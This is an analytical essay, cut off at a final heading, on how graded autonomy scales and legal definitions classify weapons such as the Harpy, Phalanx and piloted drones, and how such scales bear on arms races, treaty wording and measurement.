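# Graded autonomy scales for weapons systems and their effect on arms races

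## What does it mean for a weapon to be more or less autonomous?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (use force against) targets without further action by an operator. Very few modern weapons are entirely manual, and few can run a whole mission unaided. In most, people do part of the work of an attack and machinery does the rest. Engineers, armed forces and diplomats have tried to describe this division of labour with graded scales, which rank weapons by how much they do without a human. The scales matter to arms races because a state that sees a rival's weapons reach a higher level may want to match them, and because any treaty limiting autonomous weapons would need a way to define how much autonomy is too much.

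Autonomous weapons technology is much older than the diplomacy about it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on defence policy at the Pentagon, trace it to 1916 in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026). That year, the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. produced a light-chasing "electric dog" and promised it would lead to self-guiding boats and torpedoes. In Vietnam, American bombs steered themselves onto bridges that people had identified. In the 1980s the Pentagon fielded the Patriot air-defence missile and the Close-In Weapon System, a ship's last-ditch defence. Both can detect and fire at an incoming threat faster than a person could.

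### One attack, step by step

Armed forces call the steps of an attack a kill chain. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* notes that an interruption at any stage can break the whole process.

Suppose an army wants to destroy a self-propelled gun at the edge of a wood. A person or machine first has to find it, which only means noticing an object worth a second look. The next step is to identify the object, which may be a gun, a tractor or an inflatable decoy. If it drives off, the attacker has to track it. Selection is the decision to attack this object rather than another or none. A drone then engages it by diving on it and exploding. The last step is to assess the result and work out whether a second drone is needed.

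People can do nearly all of this themselves. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people in the crew of a single first-person-view drone (flown by a pilot through its own camera) in the war in Ukraine. The crew includes a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike.

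But machines can take over any of the steps. Software can find and identify vehicles in a video feed and track them as they move. Terminal guidance software steers a weapon through the last part of its flight after someone has chosen a target, so a drone can finish its dive even if jamming cuts the radio link. Bondar and Mande describe automatic target recognition and navigation aids as already routine in Ukraine. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the US military made a similar shift over a longer period. It automated tasks such as tracking, cueing and the timing of fire, and eventually deployed weapons that combined autonomous functions across the engagement sequence.

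Target selection is the step that matters most for the definitions. If a drone has excellent recognition software but waits for an order, a person still decides whether to attack. A landmine has no software, yet once someone has laid it, nobody decides whom it kills. Technical sophistication is therefore a poor guide to how autonomously a weapon selects its targets.

### The vocabulary

Autonomy is the degree to which a system carries out a task without human input while the task is under way. The same system can have different degrees of autonomy in different tasks. An airliner on autopilot, for example, has a good deal of autonomy in holding its course but none in choosing its destination. Specialists use the term "critical functions" only for selecting and engaging a target, so a drone's choice of which truck to hit is a critical function, but its automatic take-off is not.

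Much of the public debate instead describes autonomy by where a human stands relative to a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, as when an operator confirms the target before a loitering munition (a single-use flying weapon that waits over an area) dives on it. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it, as when a ship's crew sets its defensive gun to automatic and stays ready to switch it off. With a human out of the loop, nobody has any part in the attack after activation, as when a loitering munition with no link to its crew dives on the first radar it detects.

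The shorthand is convenient but imprecise. It describes only the decision to attack, so a missile that homes by itself on an aircraft a pilot selected still has a human in the loop. It is also not the language of American policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out, before the policy's latest revision, that "human in the loop" never appears in it.

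### The American definition

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a version from 2012. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a weapon with a human "on the loop" counts as autonomous.

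The directive's next category down is semi-autonomous weapon systems, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in, as long as the operator decides what to attack. The classification depends on what counts as a specific group, which can be a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. A missile that an officer sends at a column already in view is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same missile would be autonomous if its instructions were to destroy any tank of a certain type in the next valley.

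A weapon's category can depend on how people use it as well as on its design, so inspecting the weapon may not be enough to classify it. A "fire and forget" missile, which finds its target with its own seeker after launch, counts as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on.

The directive does not ban any of these weapons. It calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapon systems must also pass a review by senior officials before formal development and another before fielding. Systems exempt from these reviews include supervised ones that defend crewed ships or occupied bases by shooting at incoming objects. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by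 hand.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), a draft dated November, still quotes the 2023 wording as the American definition.

### The Geneva wording

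The nearest thing to an international definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems is what diplomats call a "characterization", in a report that a group of government experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The report also affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

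As Lundgren and Wood quote it, the characterization covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", and can do so "in a way that results in loss of life". This is close to the American text, but it adds the word "identify" and the condition about loss of life, whereas Directive 3000.09 also covers non-lethal force. The test is again what the weapon can do, so on a plain reading a supervised weapon is included if it could continue without its supervisor.

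Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes a decade of argument over whether to keep the word "lethal". China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States were among those that insisted on keeping it. The word may exclude fewer weapons than its defenders hope. Lundgren and Wood object that an interceptor built only to hit missiles can still cause deaths when the debris lands on a town, and it would be hard to name a weapon with an explosive warhead that could not kill somebody. Several delegations saw little harm in a broad characterization, since a weapon that fits it is not automatically illegal and any prohibition would be a separate matter.

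### Too broad, too narrow, or a matter of degree

Lundgren and Wood call the American formula and similar ones the "standard view". They show that it covers missiles that home on radar emissions, missile interceptors and even landmines, which the American directive explicitly excludes. Read literally, the formula would also cover combat dogs and the "bat bombs" of the Second World War.

At the other extreme, the British government's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, as quoted by Lundgren and Wood, defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No weapon of the time came close to meeting this definition. The document could therefore truthfully state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapon systems and did not intend to develop any, but only because it had defined them so narrowly. Doctrine from 2022 loosened the definition, though it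 remained stricter than the standard one, and repeated the assurance for armed autonomous aircraft. China made a comparable move in 2018, according to Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026). It supported a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons but tied its support to criteria that they call technologically and logically implausible.

Lundgren and Wood propose that a definition should be neutral about time, meaning that nobody should write it to guarantee that the thing defined does not yet exist. This seems right, and it matters more for arms races than they suggest. A state using the 2017 British definition could automate one step of the kill chain after another while truthfully reporting that it had no autonomous weapons, so its rivals should not find the report very reassuring.

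Horowitz and Kahn argue that autonomy is a spectrum, and that the search for a dividing line mistakenly treats it as a yes-or-no property of the hardware. Weapons differ in how much discretion they have in selecting and engaging targets, which depends partly on the technology and partly on how people choose to use it. It is therefore more useful to ask how autonomous a weapon is than whether it is autonomous.

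Horowitz and Kahn argue partly from history. If Patriot has been autonomous for forty years, a legislator learns almost nothing about a new weapon from hearing that it is "autonomous". They also argue that the word causes confusion, since one person hears "autonomous weapon" and thinks of a cruise missile that can fly without GPS, while another thinks of a machine that decides for itself whom to kill. They cite the public break in 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which was partly about the difference between "fully autonomous weapons", as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei defined them, and the Pentagon's own term, "autonomous weapon systems".

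Hepworth and colleagues report that the literature generally accepts autonomy as a spectrum, and that no agreed standard exists for establishing objectively that a weapon is "fully" autonomous. Horowitz, who also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, was the official in charge of the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, and this view suits a policy that prohibits nothing. Rules still need dividing lines along the spectrum. Under the directive, a weapon that counts as autonomous may need the approval of senior officials, while one that counts as semi-autonomous does not.

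Their account leaves a further difficulty unaddressed. If discretion depends on use, the same munition has several degrees of autonomy. A loitering munition has almost nothing to choose between when it is released for ten minutes over a stretch of sea with only one warship in it, but a great deal when it is released for a day over a city. This makes it hard to assign the munition a single numbered level of autonomy.

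### Software that only recommends

Armed forces use AI in weapons and also in decision support systems, which sift intelligence and suggest targets to commanders. Horowitz and Kahn distinguish these systems from weapons by dividing a military operation into stages. Leaders decide to begin the operation, staffs use decision support to work out the targets, and operators then use particular weapons against the targets that people have approved. A program that proposes a bridge as a target is therefore not an autonomous weapon system, even if the missile that later hits the bridge is one.

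Bondar and Mande point out that the directive's test is about function, so software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike can meet it as well as a drone can. They would extend the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits inside a munition or is "the software that commands one".

The two positions are closer than they look, because if a person really decides between the recommendation and the strike, the software falls outside Bondar and Mande's definition too. They disagree about a program that sends a target straight to a drone, with no person in between. The directive doesn't settle that case, because it excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and the dispute is over whether command software is part of the weapon. The Geneva experts' December 2025 draft, the GGE on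 LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), may be broader. It described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components, which could include a drone together with the program directing it. The harder cases will be those in which a system officially only advises, but an officer approves its recommendations so quickly that the approval is a formality.

### Arms races and the security dilemma

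An arms race is a competitive build-up in which rival states increase or improve their weapons in response to one another. Two neighbours that both buy drones only because drones have become cheap are not in an arms race, even if their purchases rise steeply. A race can begin between states that would both rather avoid one, and the usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and arm in turn. For example, a state might install automatic interceptors along its coast because it fears a surprise attack. Its neighbour cannot see the motive, but it can see that its own missiles no longer deter as they did, so it orders missiles that can get through. To the first state, these look like preparation for the attack it feared. The White House memorandum of June 2026 contains some of this reasoning. One of its grounds for adopting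 military AI faster is that competitors "continued to develop and deploy their own AI". That alone is weak evidence of a race, since a government can also cite a rival to justify a policy it wants for other reasons.

States can compete over the number of weapons they have or over their quality. In a race over numbers, each side builds more of what it already has, and its rival can at least try to count them. In a race over quality, each side tries to improve its weapons, sometimes without adding any. The drone war in Ukraine involves both. Bondar and Mande report that Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of them every month. Engineers on both sides are also working on software that would let drones operate without radio links. Autonomy is an improvement in quality, but it can also increase the number of drones an army can use. When each drone needs several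 people, an army runs short of crews before it runs short of drones, and software that does the crew's work would lift that limit.

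## What scales of autonomy exist, and how do they differ?

Engineers have used numbered scales to rank degrees of automation since the 1970s, though a loitering munition is hard to place at a single level. Most of the scales cited in debates about autonomous weapons were designed for other purposes, such as deciding how much a computer should help the operator of a seabed robot or tracking the progress of an air force's research programme. The scales therefore measure different things, and a weapon near the top of one can be near the bottom of another.

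### Ten levels from the seabed

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. Nobody could yet build a robot that would do one-off jobs on the seabed by itself, so the practical course was to leave most of the thinking to a human operator and have a computer help. The scale's levels describe how much the computer helps. The list below paraphrases a later version by Sheridan, from Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems* (2015), a NATO volume for defence policymakers.

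1. The person does everything and the computer gives no help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer cuts the list to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. **The computer carries out its recommendation, but only after the person approves.**
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and tells the person only if the person asks.
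9. The computer acts, and itself determines whether to tell the person.
10. The computer decides and does everything, and ignores the person.

Level five is the highest level at which the computer acts only if a person agrees. At level six it acts unless the person objects, so a distracted operator has in effect consented. A weapon at level five is said to have a human "in the loop", one at level six a human "on the loop", and one at level ten a human "out of the loop". The step from five to six is an obvious place for an autonomy cap, an agreed maximum level of autonomy for weapons.

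Williams and Scharre point out that levels two to four concern who makes the decision, while levels five to nine concern how the machine carries it out. Levels seven, eight and nine differ only in what the operator hears afterwards. That difference matters for an undersea robot arm, because an operator who knows what the arm has just done can correct its next movement. A report on a missile strike comes after the explosion, so it may help a commander choose the next target but makes no difference to the people the missile hit. For weapons, the scale therefore has fewer than ten meaningful levels.

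The numbers are also only a ranking. Level six is not twice as autonomous as level three, and the step from one to two can't be compared in size with the step from seven to eight. If a state announces that its drones have gone up two levels, what that means depends on where they started. Going from seven to nine changes how the drones report, while going from five to seven takes away both the operators' power to approve an attack and their chance to veto it.

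Versions of the 1978 list differ. In the one given by Dawes (2020), the computer recommends a single option at level three, while Sheridan's later version puts this at level four. The difference is small, but a treaty that referred to "level three" would have to print the full scale to be clear.

### A separate level for each function

A bigger problem is that the ten levels describe one task, and most machines do several. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by dividing a task into four functions. Information acquisition is gathering data, for example by camera or radar. Information analysis turns the data into something useful, such as a prediction of where a ship is heading. Decision selection is choosing what to do, and action implementation is doing it. Each function can have a different level of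 automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

A coastal missile battery shows why it helps to rate each function separately. Its radar scans the sea continuously, and its software separates ships from clutter. An officer picks the ship to attack, and the missile finds its own way there. The battery has no obvious place on the ten-level scale. On the 2000 model, it rates high on acquisition, analysis and action, but low on decision because a person still selects the target.

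The model was meant to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. They wanted designers to judge a system first by its effect on human performance, and then by its reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. The model does not imply that a higher level is better. A designer could reasonably automate a weapon's sensors completely and leave the decision to attack almost entirely manual.

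In 2003, NASA engineer Ryan Proud and colleagues based a scale, which Williams and Scharre reprint, on the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. They wrote eight levels of autonomy for each of the four parts. For acting, the machine waits for human approval at level three, allows a limited time for a veto at levels four and five, and permits no human interaction at level eight. Any level for one part can be combined with any level for the others, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible profiles.

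Rating each function separately produces many possible profiles, and most pairs of them have no natural order. One system clearly has more autonomy than another if it is at least as high on every function and higher on one. But if one drone analyses images very well and cannot choose a target, while a cruder one chooses targets and analyses images badly, neither outranks the other. Ranking them requires deciding how much each function counts. Williams and Scharre make a related objection, that the result depends on how the designer divided up the functions. Separate levels describe a weapon more accurately than a single level does, but they lose much of the simplicity that made levels attractive.

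### The Air Force's levels

Around 2000, Bruce Clough, an engineer at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, developed "autonomous control levels" for unmanned aircraft, which run from zero to ten. The table uses Clough's names for the levels and condenses the longer descriptions in Williams and Scharre.

| Level | Name | What the aircraft can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remotely piloted vehicle | Obeys a distant pilot |
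| 1 | Execute pre-planned mission | Flies a plan that its crew loaded beforehand |
| 2 | Changeable mission | Switches plans when its mission or condition changes |
| 3 | Robust response to real-time faults/events | Compensates for most control failures, or turns back |
| 4 | Fault/event adaptive vehicle | Works out a new route when something unexpected happens |
| 5 | Real-time multi-vehicle coordination | Flies with other aircraft under a group plan from outside |
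| 6 | Real-time multi-vehicle cooperation | Plans its flight jointly with the group to reach a goal |
| 7 | Battlespace knowledge | Estimates where enemies will go, within a limited area |
| 8 | Battlespace cognizance | Infers enemy tactics and chooses targets of opportunity |
| 9 | Battlespace swarm cognizance | Pursues strategic goals in a group without supervision |
| 10 | Fully autonomous | Does its job with little guidance of any kind |

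These levels describe the situations an aircraft can handle. They include almost nothing about what it needs permission to do, and no level requires a person to approve an attack. The choice of targets first appears at level eight, which Clough illustrates with a group of aircraft that a commander could send to hunt for Scud missile launchers with minimal supervision. An aircraft that flies in formation and never fires without an order therefore ranks above a lone munition that follows a preset route and then picks its own target.

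This was reasonable for Clough's purpose, because defence officials and designers wanted to see whether their programmes were making systems more autonomous, and formation flying is a hard technical problem. But a scale of this kind treats its highest level as the goal. If two rival air forces both used it to set targets for their engineers, each could easily treat the other's higher level as a reason to hurry. The scale does not measure whether the extra levels would win any battles, and higher levels can also bring new dangers. Williams and Scharre give the example of a level seven aircraft that attacks a friendly position because it has wrongly predicted the two sides' movements.

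Other military scales are shorter. The US Navy's Office of Naval Research used six levels, from "human operated" to "fully autonomous". At its fifth level, "mixed initiative", both the person and the machine can start an action. A NATO industrial group used four levels in 2004 to find out what degree of autonomy companies thought they could achieve safely. Level one is remote control, and level two is fixed, pre-programmed behaviour. At level three, a machine pursues goals by fixed rules, and at level four it can modify some of those rules by learning. The group placed nearly all the unmanned aircraft of the time at the first two levels.

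### ALFUS and the washing machine

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) explains that independence from humans is not enough to make a system highly autonomous. A washing machine needs no help during a wash, for example, yet few people would describe it that way. The framework came out of seventeen workshops, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began sponsoring in 2003. Much of the early work concerned the Army's Future Combat Systems, a programme that included the Pentagon's largest planned family of robots. The Army needed a way to state how much autonomy it wanted, and contractors and testers needed to know what the Army meant.

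ALFUS has three axes:

- **Mission complexity** covers such things as the number of subtasks, how closely machines must work together and how much they must replan as they go.
- **Environmental difficulty**, which the framework calls environmental complexity, covers terrain, weather, obstacles, radio interference and enemy action. A robot in a flat, open field can move almost anywhere without spoiling its task, whereas one in a collapsed building may have a single usable path.
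- **Human independence** depends partly on how much of the mission time people spend intervening and how much of the plan they write. It also depends on the kind of orders they give, from assigning a whole mission down to moving a single motor.

Evaluators can score each axis by averaging several measurements, weighted by their importance to the job. They could also combine the three axes into one number, but Huang and colleagues thought this would probably be too simple to convey a system's capability. In their framework, ALFUS, "level of autonomy" strictly means a system's position on the human-independence axis, and the other two axes provide context. The human-independence axis has five reference points: remote control, human lead, shared control, machine lead and full autonomy. Each programme may add more. The framework's examples include one set of eight levels and another of eleven,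 so two contractors could both follow ALFUS and mean different things by "level six".

The three ALFUS axes deal fairly well with the loitering munition that flies over an empty sea one day and a city the next. It is equally independent of its crew on both days, but over the city its mission is more complex and its surroundings are more difficult. ALFUS can record these changes, which a single number cannot do.

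The framework's axes overlap, as the working group admitted. In a search for earthquake victims, for example, rubble is part of the environment but also makes the mission hard. Participants also wondered whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as an unmanned vehicle when neither takes instructions from a human. The framework's definition of an unmanned system excludes missiles, rockets and artillery but includes "unattended munitions". It is unclear whether this definition covers loitering munitions, which fly like drones but explode on their targets like missiles.

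### Scales made for weapons

Noel Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that wants limits on military robots. His paper for the Geneva talks, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), adapts research on human supervision of machines to the question of which kinds of control can keep an attack lawful. The term "human control" is not exact enough by itself. A government that promises to keep a human in the loop might only mean that somebody will press a button to begin the attack, as the Catalan peace institute ICIP points out in *Losing control of our humanity*.

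The scale has five levels. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) give a slightly modified version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks the target, while a person supervises and can call off the attack.
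5. A program selects and attacks the target with no human involvement.

All five levels concern the critical functions, so they exclude navigation and formation flying, and there are no separate levels for what the machine reports afterwards. Level three corresponds to level five on the ten-level scale. For regulating weapons, the five-level scale is a large improvement on the ten-level one, though its level three still covers both an officer who studies each target for ten minutes and one who approves a new target every few seconds. Sharkey was well aware of this difference and devoted half of the 2018 paper to a primer on the psychology of human reasoning.

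Amoroso and Tamburrini use "if-then" rules to assign levels of human control. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon will perform its tasks, and the "then" part gives the level of human control that the law should require. Such rules might let a ship's gun fire automatically on the open sea but require approval for each shot in a busy harbour. The level depends on how a weapon is used, so the weapon itself does not need a single permanent level.

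Paul Scharre, who wrote an introduction to autonomy in weapon systems with Michael Horowitz in 2015, wanted to drop the single scale. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, published by War on the Rocks, he instead treats autonomy as having three independent dimensions. The first is the command-and-control relationship between human and machine, which phrases like "human in the loop" describe. The second is the complexity of the machine. The third is the type of decision the machine takes over, which matters because choosing a person to shoot is graver than choosing a flight path.

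People often confuse these three dimensions because a sophisticated machine sounds autonomous and an autonomous one sounds dangerous. A chess program can be extremely complex without being able to hurt anybody, while a tripwire attached to a grenade is dangerous but very simple. Scharre and Horowitz also recommended speaking of a weapon's "autonomous functions" rather than an autonomous weapon, much as the 2000 model gives a level to each function. The three dimensions have no numerical levels, so they cannot rank weapons by themselves. They are most useful for working out what somebody means by "more autonomous".

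Sari's (2026) legal analysis divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterizing the target in law, and establishing which particular person or object the weapon will hit (individuation). Sari then maps how people and machines share these tasks in two set-ups modelled on real weapons. The crew of a radar-hunting weapon might know before launch that every radar in the area is hostile, but they cannot know which one it will strike. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty of verification at activation. A single level of autonomy would not show that a person has done some of the legal work and the weapon has to finish the rest.

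### Three weapons on the scales

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that searches for radar emissions and dives on the source. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, has described it as a "fire and forget" autonomous weapon. Phalanx, also called the Close-In Weapon System, is a gun that can defend a ship automatically while the crew stands ready to stop it. The last weapon in the table is a small piloted drone of the kind now common in Ukraine. Its terminal guidance takes over once the pilot has locked on to a vehicle. No authority has rated all three weapons on all these scales, so the entries are judgements based on each scale's wording.

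| Scale | Harpy | Phalanx in automatic mode | Piloted drone with terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels (1978) | 10 for choosing which radar to hit | 6, or in effect 7 if the crew has no time to react | 1 for choosing the target, 7 or more for the final dive |
| Four functions (2000) | High on all four | High on all four | Low on acquisition, analysis and decision, high on action |
| Air Force control levels (0 to 10) | About 1, although choosing targets belongs to 8 | No place, since it is not an aircraft | 0 until the software takes over |
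| ALFUS | High independence, simple mission; outside the framework if it counts as a missile | High independence, simple mission; a doubtful fit on a crewed ship | Low independence, simple mission, often difficult surroundings |
| Five levels of human control | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Three dimensions | Out of the loop; fairly simple; selects a radar | On the loop; moderately complex; selects an incoming missile | In the loop; can be quite complex; steers |

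The Harpy ranks at the top of the ten-level scale and the scale of human control, but only about one step above a remotely piloted drone on the Air Force's scale. The Air Force levels are based on how well an aircraft handles faults, replans and works in a team, and the Harpy needs little of that to find a radar. The piloted drone might rank first on a scale that measured only the machine's complexity. Its software has to follow a moving truck through trees and smoke, which is harder than following a strong radio signal as the Harpy's seeker does, though a person has already made the most important decision for the drone.

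Some of the disagreement is about what the number describes. The piloted drone is at level one or level seven on the 1978 scale, depending on whether the task is choosing the truck or hitting it. A weapon's level also depends on how people use it. If the crew had to approve each engagement, the same Phalanx gun would drop to level five on the 1978 scale and level three on the scale of human control.

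If two states agreed to ban everything above "level five" without naming a scale, the weapons covered would depend on which scale was applied. On the 1978 scale, the ban would prohibit the Harpy and Phalanx's automatic mode, and perhaps the drone if the rule applied to its final dive. On the Air Force scale, all three weapons would probably be legal. On the scale of human control, the ban would prohibit nothing, because that scale stops at five.

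### The case against levels

In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department, reviewed many of the department's studies of autonomy levels and concluded that they were not useful for designing systems. According to Williams and Scharre, the board thought the studies focused too much on the computer and on defining autonomy, and too little on how computers and people work together. It also observed that one system can be at several levels at the same time.

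An unmanned patrol aircraft illustrates the board's point. It may hold its course automatically while an operator points its camera by hand. If it loses its radio link, it flies home without help, and a pilot then takes over for the landing. An engineer who has to build this aircraft learns very little from being told it is at level four.

The board recommended replacing the levels with a three-part framework. The first part, "cognitive echelon", covers how judgements are divided between the machine and people at different ranks, from the vehicle's operator up to the commander. The second, the mission timeline, covers how that division can change between take-off and landing. The third, the "trade space", covers what designers gain and lose with each choice. For example, more onboard software might make an aircraft less dependent on its radio link but harder for its commander to predict.

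In 2013, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues argued that discrete levels of autonomy are meaningless at best and dangerous at worst, according to Pittman's summary in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024). They treated autonomy as involving both self-direction and self-sufficiency, and a machine can have much of one and little of the other. A drone that navigates through heavy jamming but waits for an order to attack is self-sufficient but not very self-directed. A cruder drone whose crew lets it attack whatever its poor camera recognizes is self-directed but not very self-sufficient. A single scale would either give both drones the same level or rank one higher without showing why. The danger is that a commander will see a high level and trust the machine with jobs it does badly.

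Williams and Scharre add a more philosophical objection, that autonomy is a relation between a system, a task and a set of conditions, rather than a property an object has by itself, like mass. How autonomous a drone is therefore depends on what it is doing and where. This seems the most serious objection, because better wording for the levels would not remove it.

### Replies, and "autonomy of level n"

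Some still defend autonomy levels, partly because officials need something short. Williams and Scharre list the faults of the simple scales but say they give policymakers a reasonable idea of autonomy and are easy to write into regulations. The Defense Science Board was concerned with building machines that work well. A designer can replace a level number with a long description of who does what, but a treaty also has to state what is forbidden.

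Pittman argues that the ordinary distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous systems establishes levels, and that people need levels to compare one system with another. But a person can accept that some weapons need an operator's approval and others do not without accepting that there are ten steps in between, or that the same steps apply to every function. Pittman also proposes a way to calculate a machine's level from its visible behaviour.

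An experiment also provides evidence that levels matter. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance* (1999), thirty people ran a simulated control task with different divisions of labour between person and computer. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the chosen actions, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people recovered less well if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. Intermediate degrees of automation therefore have measurable effects, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that levels are meaningless. But the effects depended on which part of the task the computer had taken over, which supports the critics who want to discuss functions separately.

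In the most recent reply, a draft of November 2026, Lundgren and Wood build levels into a modular definition. Their base definition, which stays close to the American one, covers "machine-based" weapon systems that, "if properly functioning", can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. "Machine-based" excludes combat dogs, and "if properly functioning" keeps a weapon within the definition when a sensor breaks. Users then add terms to suit their purpose. One is "with autonomy of level n", and others specify whether the weapon is meant to be lethal, or whether it targets people or objects. A rule could then cover anti-personnel weapons above some level without covering missile interceptors.

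Lundgren and Wood respond to the complaint that a system can be at several levels at once with another version of the definition, which gives the level of autonomy "in" particular functions. These functions can be taken from the steps of the kill chain. Lundgren and Wood note that a machine tracking a target that a person has already identified is much less troubling than a machine finding the target itself, so the definition should state which functions are autonomous as well as how autonomous they are.

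The paper leaves the choice of scale to whoever writes the definition, which causes more trouble than it acknowledges. The base definition already requires that the weapon can identify, select and engage targets without human input. This leaves only levels six to ten on the 1978 scale, because at level five the machine waits for approval. Of those, levels seven to nine differ only in what the operator is told afterwards. On the five-level scale of human control, n can only be four or five. Specifying n would distinguish weapons more usefully on a scale of capability such as the Air Force's, but that scale is a poor guide to who chooses the target.

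The version with functions has the opposite problem, because it replaces "identify, select, and engage" with whichever functions the user inserts. If the user inserts only the final approach, a piloted drone with terminal guidance becomes an autonomous weapon system, even though its pilot chose the target. Lundgren and Wood might reply that a sensible user would not do this, and they want each definition to fit its purpose. But rival governments have different purposes, and each would prefer wording that covers the other's weapons. It would be safer to keep selection and engagement fixed in the definition and use the list of functions only to add detail. Negotiators would still have to agree on a scale, and on how to establish the value of n for a weapon whose owner does not want to discuss it.

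## Can a weapon's autonomy be measured, and can a rival see it?

Even if two states agreed on a scale, they would still have to work out where each weapon belongs on it. A measurement needs a defined quantity, a procedure for finding its value, and observers who get roughly the same answer when they follow the procedure. A missile's range meets these conditions well enough, but all three are hard to meet for autonomy. Existing scales differ in whether they rank permission, skill or independence. Most offer no procedure beyond choosing the description that fits best, so two competent engineers could easily choose different ones.

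Yes-or-no tests would help observers agree on a system's level of autonomy. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), which rates AI systems in general, has one for each level. Under "cognitive autonomy", a level one system processes information only when a user calls on it, and a level two system carries out scheduled or rule-based tasks. A level three system starts work in response to a change around it, and a level four system produces output without any outside trigger. Observers are more likely to agree about what triggered a program than about whether its autonomy is "high". For weapons, though, the trigger is the wrong thing to measure. A security camera that analyses a scene whenever something moves would arguably reach level three, even though it cannot attack anybody.

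### An order without distances

Levels of autonomy form an ordinal scale, meaning that they give only a ranking. Any renumbering that keeps the order is equally correct, so the ranking cannot support a conclusion that changes with the numbering.

Averages fail this test. Suppose half of one state's drones are at level two on the 1978 ten-level scale and half are at level nine, while all its rival's drones are at level five. The first state has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. But the steps from seven to nine matter little for weapons, so an analyst might reasonably renumber levels seven, eight and nine as 7, 7.1 and 7.2. The first state's average then falls to 4.6, below its rival's, although the drones haven't changed.

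Reporting the share of systems at each level is safer, because the shares do not depend on how far apart the levels are. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) summarizes a survey of space systems by Lavallee and colleagues, which found that 45% of 62 implementations were at level two on a six-level scale, 3% at level five and 8% at level six.

The spacing between levels affects the shape of any graph of military gains against autonomy level. Suppose an air force tests a drone at four levels of autonomy, and it completes 40%, 60%, 70% and 75% of its missions. If an analyst plots these results against the numbers one to four, the curve flattens, which looks like diminishing returns. If the analyst places the levels at 1, 5, 7 and 8 instead, their order is the same but the points lie on a straight line. Either way, the three steps brought gains of 20, 10 and 5 percentage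 points. But if the scale's designers had divided the first step into four smaller ones, the early gains would have looked small too. A claim about diminishing returns therefore needs to name the steps, or use a horizontal axis with real units, such as money or the number of operators per drone.

Some researchers add a measure with real units to the level. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which is about AI systems for chemistry, proposes a human-intervention rate:

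*R* = (number of mandatory human checkpoints) ÷ (number of consequential decisions)

If a drone's mission involves ten consequential decisions and its crew must approve two of them, the rate is 0.2. A drone with a rate of 0.4 needs approval for twice the share of its decisions. The measure can also distinguish two systems assigned the same autonomy level. But it counts every decision equally, so a drone that needs approval for its altitude looks as dependent on its crew as one that needs approval for its target. The rate also depends on how finely someone divides the mission into decisions. An engineer who recorded route planning as five decisions instead of one would lower the rate without changing the drone.

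### Scoring a machine by watching it

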